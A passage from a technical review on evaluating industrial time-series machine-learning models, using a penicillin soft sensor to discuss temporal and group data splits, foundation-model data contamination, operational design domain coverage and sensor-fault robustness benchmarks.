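| It will work on a new batch | Keep all records from a batch on the same side | Drift between years, if the batches are in random order |
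| It will work on a new vessel | Train on three vessels and test on a fourth | How much other vessels differ from the fourth |
| It will work at a new site | Train at two plants and test at a third | The same question for sites, often with very few to test |

Engineers can also combine these splits, for example by training on early batches from three vessels and testing on later batches from a fourth. This is the best test for a plant about to commission a new vessel, but it is harder than necessary for a plant that will keep using the same vessels.

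The groups that matter aren't always obvious. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person in a mine from their smartphone's measurements of small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random split overstated the score by 0.14 compared with a test on an unfamiliar phone, and by 0.41 compared with a test on an unfamiliar person. A team that tested only on unfamiliar phones would have missed the larger overstatement. In a fermentation plant, the equivalent of the person could be the shift that takes the samples.

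One later period may be unusual, so engineers often repeat the temporal test. In rolling-origin evaluation, they train on all the data up to a date, test on the next period, then move the date forward and repeat. The shipping-container study did this for 16 successive months. With four years of penicillin batches, engineers could test on the second, third and fourth years in turn. If the errors were 0.8, 0.9 and 1.6 g/L, finding out what changed in the fourth year would matter more than the average of 1.1 g/L.

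The rounds aren't fully comparable, because the early ones have less training data. Chittamuru and colleagues therefore divided their record into ten periods and skipped the first five. In each later round, they trained on the first 80% of the data so far and validated on the rest. They also tried separate blocks, training and testing each model within one stretch of time. This shows whether a method works consistently across seasons or voyages, but not whether a model trained in one season works in the next.

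### The case for ordinary cross-validation

In ordinary cross-validation, engineers divide the data into, say, five random parts and use each part once as the test set. Every record contributes to both training and testing, which is valuable when there are few batches. Some statisticians defend this method even for time series.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo proved in 2018 that it can be valid for autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values:

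*y*ₜ = *f*(*y*ₜ₋₁, …, *y*ₜ₋ₚ) + *e*ₜ

Here *p* is the number of past values that the model uses and *e*ₜ is the part of the new value that they can't explain. The main condition is that these errors are uncorrelated. If so, the model has already used all the information about *y*ₜ in the neighbouring values, and having them in the training data gives it no unfair advantage. The proof also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.

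Engineers can check the first condition by measuring whether successive errors are correlated. The penicillin soft sensor would probably fail this check, because an estimate that is 1 g/L too high at one laboratory sample is likely to be too high at the next. Stationarity is harder to defend in any plant that changes its strain or raw materials. The result is therefore most useful for short-term forecasts of a stable process, such as the load on a machine that repeats the same cycle.

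Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič later compared the methods on how well each estimated a forecasting model's error on data the model had not seen. Cross-validation with contiguous blocks worked on stationary series. On series that changed over time, repeated tests on later periods gave the most accurate estimates. This agrees with the circuit-board results and supports rolling-origin evaluation rather than a single temporal split.

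A single late period is a weak basis for a forecast of the next one. Let *σ*₁ be the standard deviation of the soft sensor's average error from year to year, and *σ*₂ the standard deviation between batches within a year. After tests on *k* years with *n* batches each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(*σ*₁²/*k* + *σ*₂²/(*kn*))

Suppose *σ*₁ is 0.3 g/L and *σ*₂ is 0.5 g/L. One test year with 26 batches gives a standard error of 0.32 g/L. Ten times as many batches in the same year would reduce it only to 0.30 g/L, but three test years with 26 batches each would reduce it to 0.18 g/L. This calculation treats the years as independent, which is optimistic if the plant drifts steadily in one direction.

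Training results also depend on chance, because a neural network that starts from different random values ends up as a slightly different model. Platte and colleagues therefore train each configuration many times and decide whether to install it based on the 5% quantile, the score that only the worst 5% of runs fall below. One configuration easily passed a test based on the average score, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of the score expected from guessing.

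Another objection is that a temporal test withholds the newest data from training. If the fourth year is the test set, the model trains only on the first three. The plant will probably retrain on all four years before installing the model, because the latest batches are the most similar to the next ones. Nobody has then tested the installed model, which may do better than the test suggested. Vela and colleagues found that many models get worse with age, so the test period should match the planned interval between retrainings. For example, a plant that retrains every three months learns little from a model's error after a year.

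Random splits may still be useful during development. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), a random split of the TabReD data performed about as well as the paper's improved temporal split, though its results were less stable. Developers could use a random split to choose a model's settings, as long as they set aside data from a later period to estimate the model's error.

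### Splitting against the pre-training data

A time-series foundation model adds another source of leakage, because its pre-training data may include the plant's test data. Splitting the plant's own records doesn't prevent this. Private plant records are unlikely to be in the pre-training data, but the 100 simulated penicillin batches could be, because they have been public since 2019.

Checking for overlap is difficult. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSFMAudit* that the same series can reappear under a new name, on another scale or in different windows. For instance, one public dataset of electricity demand is part of another with all values divided by 1,000. An unusually low error doesn't prove overlap, since a model can easily forecast a smooth seasonal series it has never seen.

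Their method, TSFMAudit, briefly trains the model on the suspect dataset and measures the relative fall in its error, *d*, and the distance its parameters move, *w*. The ratio *d*/*w* is high if the model improves a lot with little change, which suggests that it may already have been trained on the data. An easy dataset can also produce a high ratio, so TSFMAudit repeats the procedure with four reference models that were not pre-trained on time series. A simple classifier then compares the results. Li and colleagues set its threshold so that it flags no clean dataset in a validation sample.

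Li and colleagues tried this on six foundation models and 137 datasets. The best version had a balanced accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of contaminated datasets the method catches and the share of clean ones it clears. If it had cleared every clean dataset, a score of 0.60 would mean it caught only about a fifth of the contaminated ones. The true labels are also uncertain, because Li and colleagues inferred them from developers' disclosures about their training data.

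In a second trial, they applied the method to 50 datasets from the TIME benchmark, whose builders collected the data after all six models had been released. The method raised no alarm for 97% of the model-dataset pairs. This shows that false alarms are rare, but a method that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%. A plant can therefore take an alarm seriously, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the data are new to the model.

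A safer approach is to test on private records from after the pre-training data end. The date matters even for private records, because a foundation model trained on other sites' electricity demand in 2025 has indirect information about that year's weather, which would help it "forecast" the plant's own demand in 2025. The plant should ask the vendor when the pre-training data end, then start its test period after that date.

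### A comparison that would settle the question

Most of these studies show that random and temporal splits give different scores, but not which score is closer to the model's error in later use. Platte and colleagues come closest to checking this over a long period. They returned to one of their mines after 34 months and tested the unchanged models with a new phone and a person whose data was not used in training. Precision (the share of location predictions that were correct) had a 5% quantile of 0.39 over 299 repeated trainings, about 16 times the level of chance. But the phone, the person and the date all changed at once, the researchers could reach only 42 of the 95 original location classes, and they had to reconstruct the markers. The result therefore can't show how much of the loss was due to time, or how well a temporal split would have predicted it.

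Plants could do a better comparison with records they already have. They would choose a past date, such as the start of 2023, and give a team only the data available then, leaving out laboratory results that arrived later. The team would build a model and estimate its error with a random split, a group split, a single temporal split and rolling-origin evaluation. Someone else would then run the unchanged model on the records from 2023 to 2025 and compare its errors with the four estimates. For a foundation model, the pre-training data would also have to end before 2023.

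A convincing study would need several dozen processes and several starting dates for each. Some of the processes should be stable, since ordinary cross-validation is most likely to predict later performance well there. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with models that the plant retrains on a schedule, because few plants would leave a soft sensor unchanged for three years. They should measure the error of each estimate and count how often the estimates would have led to the wrong decision. For example, if a plant tolerates missing 1% of defects and the model actually misses 9%, an estimate of 7% would still lead the plant to reject the model, but an estimate of 0.8% would lead it to accept the model.

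## Can coverage of the operating conditions be measured?

Even with the right split, engineers test a model only under the conditions that occurred in the test period. If no operator steered a penicillin batch in the fourth year, a test on that year can't show how well the soft sensor works under operator control. ODD coverage is supposed to reveal such gaps. Engineers can measure it in several ways, but they first have to write down the operating conditions precisely enough to count them.

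### From cars to aircraft and factories

The ODD comes from automated driving, where engineers used it to state the places, weather and times of day in which a car should be able to drive itself. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that aviation has since adopted the concept and other fields are following. They divide an ODD into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as a car's speed. The ontology describes how the parameters depend on one another, as a car's smallest turning circle depends on its speed. Windmann and colleagues' card requires an ODD for industrial time-series models.

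The *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is non-binding guidance, applies the idea to any aviation system that contains a machine-learning model. In the paper, the operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole system should work. The ODD describes the conditions for the machine-learning part, in the detail that developers need to select training data. It can include parameters that matter only to the model, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image. Its ranges can be narrower than the OD's if the model performs well enough in only part of the OD. In exceptional cases they can be wider, because this may improve the model.

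In the penicillin plant, the OD might include both recipe-fed and operator-fed batches, while the developers restrict the soft sensor's ODD to recipe-fed ones. Thirty recipe-fed batches could then cover the whole ODD, but the plant still has to harvest the operator-fed batches. A vendor can raise its ODD coverage by narrowing the ODD, without collecting new data, so the plant should also ask for coverage of the OD or decide what its operators will do when the soft sensor is outside its ODD.

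EASA also asks for data that are both complete and representative. Complete data cover every part of the ODD, while representative data contain its conditions in the proportions that occur in operation. These aims can conflict. If one batch in 50 has a fault, a representative set of 100 batches contains only two faulty ones. Adding 30 simulated faults makes the set more complete, but the model's average error on the set no longer estimates its average error in the plant.

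### A range for each sensor

The simplest ODD gives a minimum and a maximum for each parameter. Engineers then check how much of each range the data reach.

Setting a separate range for each variable allows combinations that can't occur. A penicillin batch might run from hour 0 to hour 230 and the vessel might weigh between 60 and 110 tonnes, but it can't weigh 110 tonnes at hour 5, because operators add the feeds gradually. Engineers who tried to test everything inside the ranges would waste effort on impossible batches. A program that checked only the ranges would also accept a reading of 110 tonnes at hour 5, even though such a reading almost certainly means the scale is broken.

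Checking each variable's range separately can also miss a combination that does occur. In this invented example, the recipe raises the sugar feed and the air supply together, but a later controller raises one while lowering the other.

| Sugar feed | Air supply | Training batches | Later batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 50 | 0 |
| Low | High | 0 | 50 |
| High | Low | 0 | 50 |
| High | High | 50 | 0 |

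Half the batches in each set have a high feed, and half have a high air supply. Suppose the readings within "low" and "high" are also distributed the same way in both sets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance *D*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, is then zero for both parameters. So is the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gaps over the whole range:

*W* = ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| d*x*

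*W* is the average distance readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike *D*, it grows with the size of a shift. But neither distance detects the change here, even though every later batch has a combination of feed and air supply that was absent from the training data.

EASA lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among the methods for individual parameters, but warns that checking these alone may be too shallow for images and other high-dimensional data. The penicillin soft sensor has the same problem, since each input window contains 2,760 values (120 readings of 23 variables).

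### Counting combinations

A plot of feed against air supply would have shown the gap at once. Engineers can find such gaps systematically by dividing each parameter into bins and counting the data points in every combination of bins. EASA suggests this as one way to assess completeness.

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A plant that runs 26 penicillin batches a year records about 30,000 rows of sensor data in that time. Even if every row had a different combination, the plant would need more than 300 years to cover them all. In practice it would take far longer, because consecutive readings, taken 12 minutes apart, usually fall into the same bins.

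Pairwise testing reduces the number of cells to cover by considering only two parameters at a time. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bins, so there are 1,125 pairwise cells. One test case fills 45 of these cells, one for each pair.

Reaching every cell once is feasible, but showing that the model works in each takes many more cases. About 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Each pair has 25 cells, so running 300 tests in every cell would take at least 25 × 300 = 7,500 test cases. This minimum assumes that every case counts fully towards all 45 pairs. At 26 batches a year, 7,500 batches would take 288 years. Using individual laboratory values as test cases would reduce this to about 15 years, but values from the same batch aren't independent.

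Pairwise testing also misses failures that need three or more conditions at once. Four tests are enough to cover all pairs of these three parameters:

| Test | Sugar feed | Air supply | Cooling water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | Normal | Low | Warm |
| 3 | High | Normal | Warm |
| 4 | High | Low | Normal |

Pairwise coverage is 100%, but no test combines a high feed, a low air supply and warm cooling water. That combination may be the hardest case for the soft sensor, because the fungus has plenty of sugar but little oxygen, and the vessel is difficult to cool.

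With the ten parameters above, 7,500 cases cover at most 7,500 of the 9.8 million full combinations, or fewer than one in a thousand. If engineers drew the cases evenly and at random, a given combination of bins from three parameters would appear about 60 times, and one from five parameters two or three times. Cases arranged to fill the pairwise cells as efficiently as possible may miss some three-way combinations entirely.

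The result also depends on how the bins are chosen. With ten bins per parameter instead of five, the number of full combinations rises from about ten million to ten billion. With a single bin for each parameter, one batch would give 100% coverage. The bins usually describe a single moment, while the soft sensor uses a whole day of readings. A high feed that began ten minutes ago may affect the estimate differently from one that has lasted since yesterday, although both fall into the same bin.

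### Counting only the combinations that matter

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (April 2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a way to make a full count manageable. They first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, if this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety. They then examine how the remaining parameters depend on one another and whether the relation follows from physics or has to be estimated from data. They use this to exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless. They divide the rest into bins, which should be finer where a parameter has more influence on safety.

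The last step is to check which combinations the tests have reached:

ODD coverage = admissible combinations with at least one data point / all admissible combinations

Coverage is sufficient only if its value is 1. If it is lower, a program lists the missing combinations of operating conditions, and engineers turn them into new test scenarios and repeat the count.

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They first reduced the count by treating two of its five variables as fixed.

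| Variable | Range | Bins in the full count | Bins after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical speed of the other aircraft | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

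They then used the physics of the encounter. Two aircraft are in danger only if the difference in their altitudes can shrink to 100 feet before they meet. If the other aircraft flies level, the largest relevant difference with *τ* seconds left is

*h*(*τ*) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × *τ*/60)

With 10 seconds left, for example, only differences of up to about 630 feet matter. From about 26 seconds, the whole range matters. They also excluded cases in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, about 60% fewer than 192,000.

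The data came from the team's earlier simulations. Its 1.97 million rows covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%, with an average of about 300 rows for each combination covered. After the exclusions, coverage fell to 2,001 of 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%, because the exclusions removed 69% of the combinations in the data but only 60% of all combinations. The low figures are not surprising, since nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but they show that a large dataset can cover few of the possible operating conditions.

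The case study shows that the method can find gaps, but not yet that engineers can close them. The team didn't simulate the 74,415 missing combinations, and it didn't need the step that merges parameters, which larger ODDs would depend on. The claim that the reduction loses nothing relevant to safety depends on what the team excluded. Because the other aircraft's vertical speed is fixed, even full coverage would apply only to encounters in which that aircraft flies level. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, because a model that gives the wrong advice then could send them back towards each other.

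For the penicillin soft sensor, the method could rule out a full vessel at hour 5, since the weight follows from the initial charge and the feeds added so far. It would be wrong to also rule out a high sugar feed with a low air supply. Sugar feed and air supply have risen together because of the recipe, not because of physics, and a new controller could vary them separately. Stefani and colleagues allow engineers to exclude combinations that are merely unlikely, but only if the certification authority agrees. Excluding high sugar feed with low air supply on those grounds would hide the gap in coverage that the plant needs to find.

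The method also needs parameters that engineers can put in order. Fungus strains have no order, so the plant would have to do a separate count for each one. The method gives every combination equal weight, so a condition that occurs daily counts no more than one that occurs once in ten years. That suits a search for gaps, but an engineer with time for only 20 more tests would probably start with the common or dangerous conditions.

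### An ODD drawn from the data

Experts can't always say in advance which combinations are normal. Christensen and colleagues, who also work at DLR, therefore derive the ODD from recorded data. Their method, published in January 2026, places a bell-shaped function around each recorded point. The function has the value 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter, the value at *x* for recorded point *i* is

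*αᵢ*(*x*) = exp(−½ ((*x* − *xᵢ*)/*sᵢ*)²)

Here *sᵢ* is the width of the function. The method combines the values for all points into a single affinity:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. For example, the recorded pH values might be 6.50 and 6.52, with a width of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.2. A new reading of 6.53 then has an affinity of 0.92 and is inside the ODD, while a reading of 6.56 has an affinity of 0.14 and is outside.

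The engineers use held-out data to set the threshold, according to how many valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. They can also supply points they know lie outside the ODD, such as readings from contaminated batches. If the affinity at one of these points is too high, the method narrows the function that contributes most and repeats this until all such points lie outside the ODD. The same data always produce the same ODD, regardless of the order in which they are entered. Christensen and colleagues support the method with synthetic benchmarks, an aviation application and a proof that, under certain assumptions, the derived region converges in volume.

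Such an ODD can follow curved and irregular boundaries that a list of ranges can't describe. It is closely related to an estimate of how densely the data lie in each region. This is an advantage over simpler geometric measures, according to a comparison by Hirschle and colleagues that Stefani and colleagues summarise. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents around all the data, counts gaps inside the data as covered. In the feed example, it would include a medium feed with a medium air supply, although no batch was run that way. Spheres around the data points avoid this, but the result depends heavily on their radius.

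However, an ODD drawn from the training data can't reveal a gap in those data. Every recorded point used to build the ODD has an affinity of 1 and therefore lies inside it, so the training data cover it by construction. If the plant derives the ODD from recipe batches, operator control lies outside the ODD instead of appearing as an uncovered part of it. Testing with other recipe batches doesn't help much either, because the engineers chose the threshold so that most such batches would fall inside. The method can also build errors into the ODD. If a pH probe drifted unnoticed in several training batches, its false readings become part of the normal conditions.

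The derived ODD is more useful as a monitor. In the feed example, it could warn the operators as soon as the new controller combined a high feed with a low air supply. To measure coverage, a plant could derive the ODD from all its operating records, including those of operator-controlled batches, and compare the training and test data with it. This would reveal conditions that have occurred at the plant but that the developers left out. Someone would still have to add conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as a planned change of nutrient supplier.

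### Trying the measures on aviation data

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) compares methods more broadly. It reports on a two-year, EU-funded project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the aviation agency. To study completeness and representativeness, they reviewed more than 80 publications, selected methods and tried them first on small or familiar datasets. They then applied the suitable ones to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic radio, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and preventing collisions between drones and other aircraft.

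One method searches for maximum uncovered patterns, which are the most general combinations of labels with too few records. It starts with single labels and adds others one at a time. Once a pattern has too few records, the search can skip its more specific versions, which can't have more records. In the feed example, it would find 50 batches with a high feed, 50 with a low air supply and none with both. In the radio recordings, it found that women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents were especially rare. The MLEAP Consortium took this as a sign that the transcription model might be weak for these speakers, and recommended a separate test to find out. The method also works for labels without an order, so a plant could use it for strains and suppliers if someone has recorded them.

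Another method, principal component analysis, projects data with many dimensions onto two axes that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Engineers then look for empty areas in the plot, but these are hard to interpret. The plot of the drone data had unexpected gaps, probably because most of the parameters took only 5 to 12 different values. In a public dataset of 13,910 measurements from chemical sensors, the points for acetone were widely scattered, although acetone was the most common of the six gases. The consortium thought it was probably wrong to call these data incomplete, but that engineers should still expect a model to do worse on acetone.

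Such a plot can easily mislead, as the lightning damage example shows. The consortium had only 37 photographs of this damage, and the damaged areas formed a sparse cloud in the plot. It couldn't tell whether the range of possible damage was narrow and the sample unrepresentative, or the range was wide and the sample too small. It then added 20 altered copies of each example, and the cloud filled up, which it interpreted as better completeness. But altered copies of 37 photographs don't show any new lightning strikes. The consortium's measurements of entropy, which here indicates how varied an image's pixels are, also cast doubt on that interpretation, because the copies added little complexity to the images. Similarly, if a penicillin plant made 20 noisy copies of each batch's data, the copies would fill many more bins without adding a new strain or control mode.

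Some measures failed even simpler checks. One score for the similarity of two datasets should be 1 when they are identical, but repeated runs on two identical sets of speech recordings gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66. The consortium traced this largely to the program that converted speech into numbers, which seemed to give different results for the same recording. With another program, the score was 0.96.

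The MLEAP Consortium concluded that no single method is enough and that engineers should combine several, some before training and some after, with expert judgement. It regarded an absolute measure of how well a dataset captures the real conditions as an open challenge. The later DLR count doesn't quite meet that challenge, because its 2.6% is exact only for the parameters and bins that the engineers chose. The consortium couldn't measure whether such choices are the right ones.

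### Data in a region and accuracy in that region

DLR counts a combination as covered as soon as one scenario falls into it, even if the model gave the wrong advice there. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". It also matters whether the data in a region are for training or testing. This table gives invented figures for a penicillin soft sensor whose average error must be at most 1.2 g/L.

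| Condition | Training batches | Test batches | Mean absolute error (g/L) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 60 | 20 | 0.9 | Accurate enough |
| Operator control | 20 | 8 | 2.3 | Covered, but not accurate enough |
| New nutrient supplier | 0 | 6 | 1.0 | Missing from training, but accurate in a small test |
| High feed, low air supply | 0 | 0 | – | Unknown |

A single coverage figure would not distinguish between the first two rows, although the plant should use the soft sensor only in the first. Whether the new supplier counts as covered depends on which data the engineers use, because the condition is covered in testing but not in training. The test result is more important.

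Zong and colleagues' penicillin models show this distinction in practice. The LSTM and XGBoost learned from the same recipe batches, which didn't cover operator control. Under operator control, the LSTM's error nearly tripled, while XGBoost's fell. The coverage of the training data couldn't have predicted both results, since it was the same for the two models.

None of the results described here shows that higher ODD coverage predicts a lower error in use. Stefani and colleagues report how many combinations their data reached, but not how often the collision-avoidance model was wrong in them. The MLEAP Consortium found rare accents but left accuracy to a later test. Some indirect evidence suggests a link. In Vieira and colleagues' study, a neural network did worse on bearings that weren't in its training data, and the circuit-board models missed more defects in later data, some of which formed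 new clusters. But neither study calculated ODD coverage and compared it with the errors.

A plant could test whether coverage is linked to the model's error. For each new batch, engineers would record how many training batches had the same combination of conditions, and later compare this count with the model's error on the batch. They would need to test several models, because the LSTM and XGBoost reacted so differently to the same gap. They should also check whether the count helps predict the error beyond what the error measured under those conditions before installation can predict. If it doesn't, ODD coverage would still help the plant decide which conditions to test next, but it wouldn't be a reason to trust the model in the conditions already covered.

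## Do fault and stress scenarios predict behaviour in a plant?

Many untested conditions, especially faults, are too rare to wait for and too expensive to cause on purpose. Engineers therefore imitate them in recorded data and measure how much the model's error grows. Such tests have repeatedly found weaknesses that tests on ordinary data miss. It is much less certain that they predict what happens when a real probe fails, because few studies have compared simulated faults with recorded ones.

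### Building a catalogue

The best entry in a scenario catalogue is a recorded episode, such as a batch in which the pH probe failed while the laboratory kept measuring penicillin, because it includes side effects that nobody would have thought to simulate. But such episodes are rare and often unlabelled. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (2019) describes this problem for temperature and soil-moisture sensors. The researchers didn't know which readings were faulty, so they couldn't count the faults their detectors missed. To get around this, they added artificial spikes and noise to the data at known positions.

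Slow faults are particularly hard to find in old records. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) simulates four faults in meters that measure mixed flows: complete failure, loss of precision, a sudden offset and a slow drift. The first three quickly change the average or the spread of the difference between forecast and reading. The drift changes the average so slowly that engineers could mistake it for a normal change in working conditions. A fault catalogue built only from recorded episodes may therefore contain too large a share of abrupt faults.

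Simulated faults can have a similar bias. *FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset of robot movements, includes simulated faults only if they had a physical effect. The paper acknowledges that this favours faults that are easier to detect.

The ODD helps engineers narrow down the faults a model has to tolerate, but they still have to choose among them. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025) rates faults in an electric bicycle for plausibility, frequency and criticality. A speed sensor stuck at one value scores 4, 4 and 5, while a delayed one scores 1, 1 and 3. Rating criticality separately keeps a rare but dangerous fault in the catalogue. A list that suits one system may not suit another. On the bicycle, an amplification error, which makes readings too large or too small by a constant factor, scores 1 on everything. Yet *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* includes a related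 fault, attenuation, among the eight scenarios of its May 2026 benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, because studies of aerospace sensors report it.

The table shows all eight scenarios. "SD" is the standard deviation of a sensor's readings in the training data.

| Fault | Change to the input window | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A constant offset | 0.75 SD |
| Attenuation | Readings move towards their average | A quarter of the original deviation |
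| Noise | A random error on every reading | Errors with a spread of 1 SD |
| Spike | One false reading per affected sensor | 7.5 SD |
| Time stretch | Half the window runs too slowly | 5 times too slow |
| Time compression | Half the window runs too fast, and the last value may repeat | 10 times too fast |
| Stuck sensor | Affected sensors repeat an old value | Almost the whole window |
| Missing data | All sensors repeat their last values together | About half the window |

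"Drift" here means an offset that stays constant throughout the window. This is a reasonable approximation for the penicillin soft sensor if its pH probe drifts over several days, because the soft sensor uses only one day of data at a time.

### How strong to make a fault

SensorFault-Bench gives every fault a severity *s* from 0 (no disturbance) to 1 (the strongest setting) and interpolates between the two. At *s* = 0.5, for example, the noise has a spread of 0.5 SD. For every fault except missing data, the number of affected sensors also grows with severity, up to half of all sensors. For the penicillin soft sensor, which has 23 inputs, that would be 6 sensors at *s* = 0.5 and 12 at *s* = 1.

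Some of the settings draw on published fault sizes, such as offsets of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value in aerospace sensors. But the settings are common stress levels chosen to make datasets comparable, not estimates of what happens in a particular plant. Measuring severity in standard deviations can make a fault unrealistically small. If a controller holds the pH so steady that its standard deviation is 0.05, the strongest drift in the benchmark is less than 0.04. The harvest requirement in the safety argument allowed for a probe drift of 0.2, more than five times as much.

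A plant should therefore set severity in physical units. For example, technicians can record how far a pH probe has drifted each time they recalibrate it. After a few years, the plant would know the usual range of drift and could test the soft sensor across that range and somewhat beyond it.

Developers who train a model on simulated faults should test it on different ones. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) uses different fault magnitudes for development and testing, so the system can't pass by memorising the magnitudes used in the test. Its 31,500 groups of readings, each with a simulated fault in one sensor, reuse only 217 operating points from one healthy engine, so the number of simulated tests is a poor guide to how many real conditions they cover.

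### One score for ten disturbances

*Quantifying Robustness*, published in April 2025, combines the results of all scenarios into one score. The study trained nine neural-network architectures on six datasets, including records from electricity customers, transformers and a water treatment testbed. Each model forecast 30 time steps from the previous 90. The researchers then applied ten disturbances to 10% of the sensors and calculated, for each one,

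*R* = average of (error on the original sample / error on the disturbed sample)

The average covers the test samples and all severities from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the disturbance did not increase the error, and a score near 0 means the error grew enormously. The overall robustness score is the product of the ten values.

The table shows five of the nine architectures. The errors are mean squared errors on standardised data, so they have no unit. All values are averages over the six datasets.

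| Model | Type | Test error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | **0.259** | 0.275 |
| Informer | Attention-based | 0.355 | 0.475 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 0.462 | 0.595 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.502 | **0.641** |
| Mamba | State-space | 0.718 | 0.519 |

DLinear had the lowest test error of all nine models and also the lowest robustness score. The LSTM had the highest robustness score, although its test error was almost twice DLinear's. An engineer who looked only at test error would have missed DLinear's sensitivity to faults.

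The LSTM's higher score doesn't make it the better choice. If a fault adds 0.2 to the error of both models, DLinear's ratio is 0.259/0.459 = 0.56 and the LSTM's is 0.502/0.702 = 0.71, even though DLinear is still more accurate. The published averages suggest that DLinear also stays more accurate under the tested disturbances. If all ten were equally harmful, the overall scores would correspond to about 0.88 per disturbance for DLinear and 0.96 for the LSTM, which would put their errors under a disturbance at roughly 0.29 and 0.52. This is a rough estimate because the datasets differ a lot, and DLinear could still fail badly under one particular fault.

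The result also depends on how engineers combine the scenario scores. Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 in four scenarios. The mean is 0.725, which hides the failure. The minimum is 0.2, which shows the failure but ignores the other scenarios. The product is 0.146. The researchers chose the product because one complete failure lowers it sharply and each moderate weakness lowers it further.

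However, the product falls as the catalogue grows. Four scores of 0.9 give 0.66 and ten give 0.35, although the model performs equally well under every fault. Products from catalogues of different lengths are therefore not comparable. The geometric mean would avoid this, since it is 0.9 in both cases. For the model with one failure, it is 0.62. But it would still count noise five times if the catalogue contained five kinds of noise.

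Averaging the ratios can also hide very large errors. For example, suppose two test samples both have an error of 1 without a fault. If the fault leaves the first error unchanged and raises the second to 10, the score is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. If the second error rises to 100 instead, the score only falls to 0.505, although operators would certainly notice the difference.

### Why SensorFault-Bench reports three numbers

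SensorFault-Bench avoids this last problem by averaging the errors first and then dividing:

*D* = average error with the fault / average error without it

In the example, *D* is 5.5 for the smaller failure and 50.5 for the larger one. The benchmark calculates *D* for each of the eight faults and reports the highest value as the worst-scenario ratio. It also reports the clean error (without faults) and the absolute error in the worst scenario.

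The researchers tested seven forecasting models on four datasets: air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, and road traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. The traffic results show why one number isn't enough.

| Model | Clean error | Worst-scenario ratio | Error in worst scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST (attention-based) | **0.453** | 1.676 | 0.759 | Missing data |
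| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 0.575 | 1.265 | **0.728** | Missing data |
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 | Stuck sensor |
| TSMixer (simple network layers) | 0.631 | 1.290 | 0.814 | Missing data |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.684 | **1.177** | 0.806 | Missing data |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.726 | 1.284 | 0.932 | Missing data |
| Seasonal-naive forecast | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 | Missing data |

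A different model has the lowest error in each column. The seasonal-naive forecast has the second-lowest ratio because it is already so inaccurate that missing data can't make it much worse. The GRU on the transformer data is an even clearer example of an inaccurate model with a low ratio. Its ratio was the lowest there, at 1.06, but even with intact sensors its error was higher than the naive forecast's (0.664 against 0.634).

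No architecture was the most robust on every dataset. DLinear had the lowest ratio on the traffic data but the highest, 1.63, on the Beijing data. This is a reason to be careful with the earlier finding that recurrent networks are robust and DLinear is not.

Chronos-2, the winner on fev-bench, did poorly here. Its clean error was about the same as that of repeating the last value on the Beijing data (0.349 against 0.353) and slightly worse on the wind turbine data (0.401 against 0.389). On the transformer and traffic data it had the highest ratios of all seven models, 1.45 and 1.91, both with stuck sensors. The researchers suggest that a model not trained on the task can't easily distinguish a stuck sensor from a stable process, but they didn't test this. Chronos-2 was the only foundation model they evaluated.

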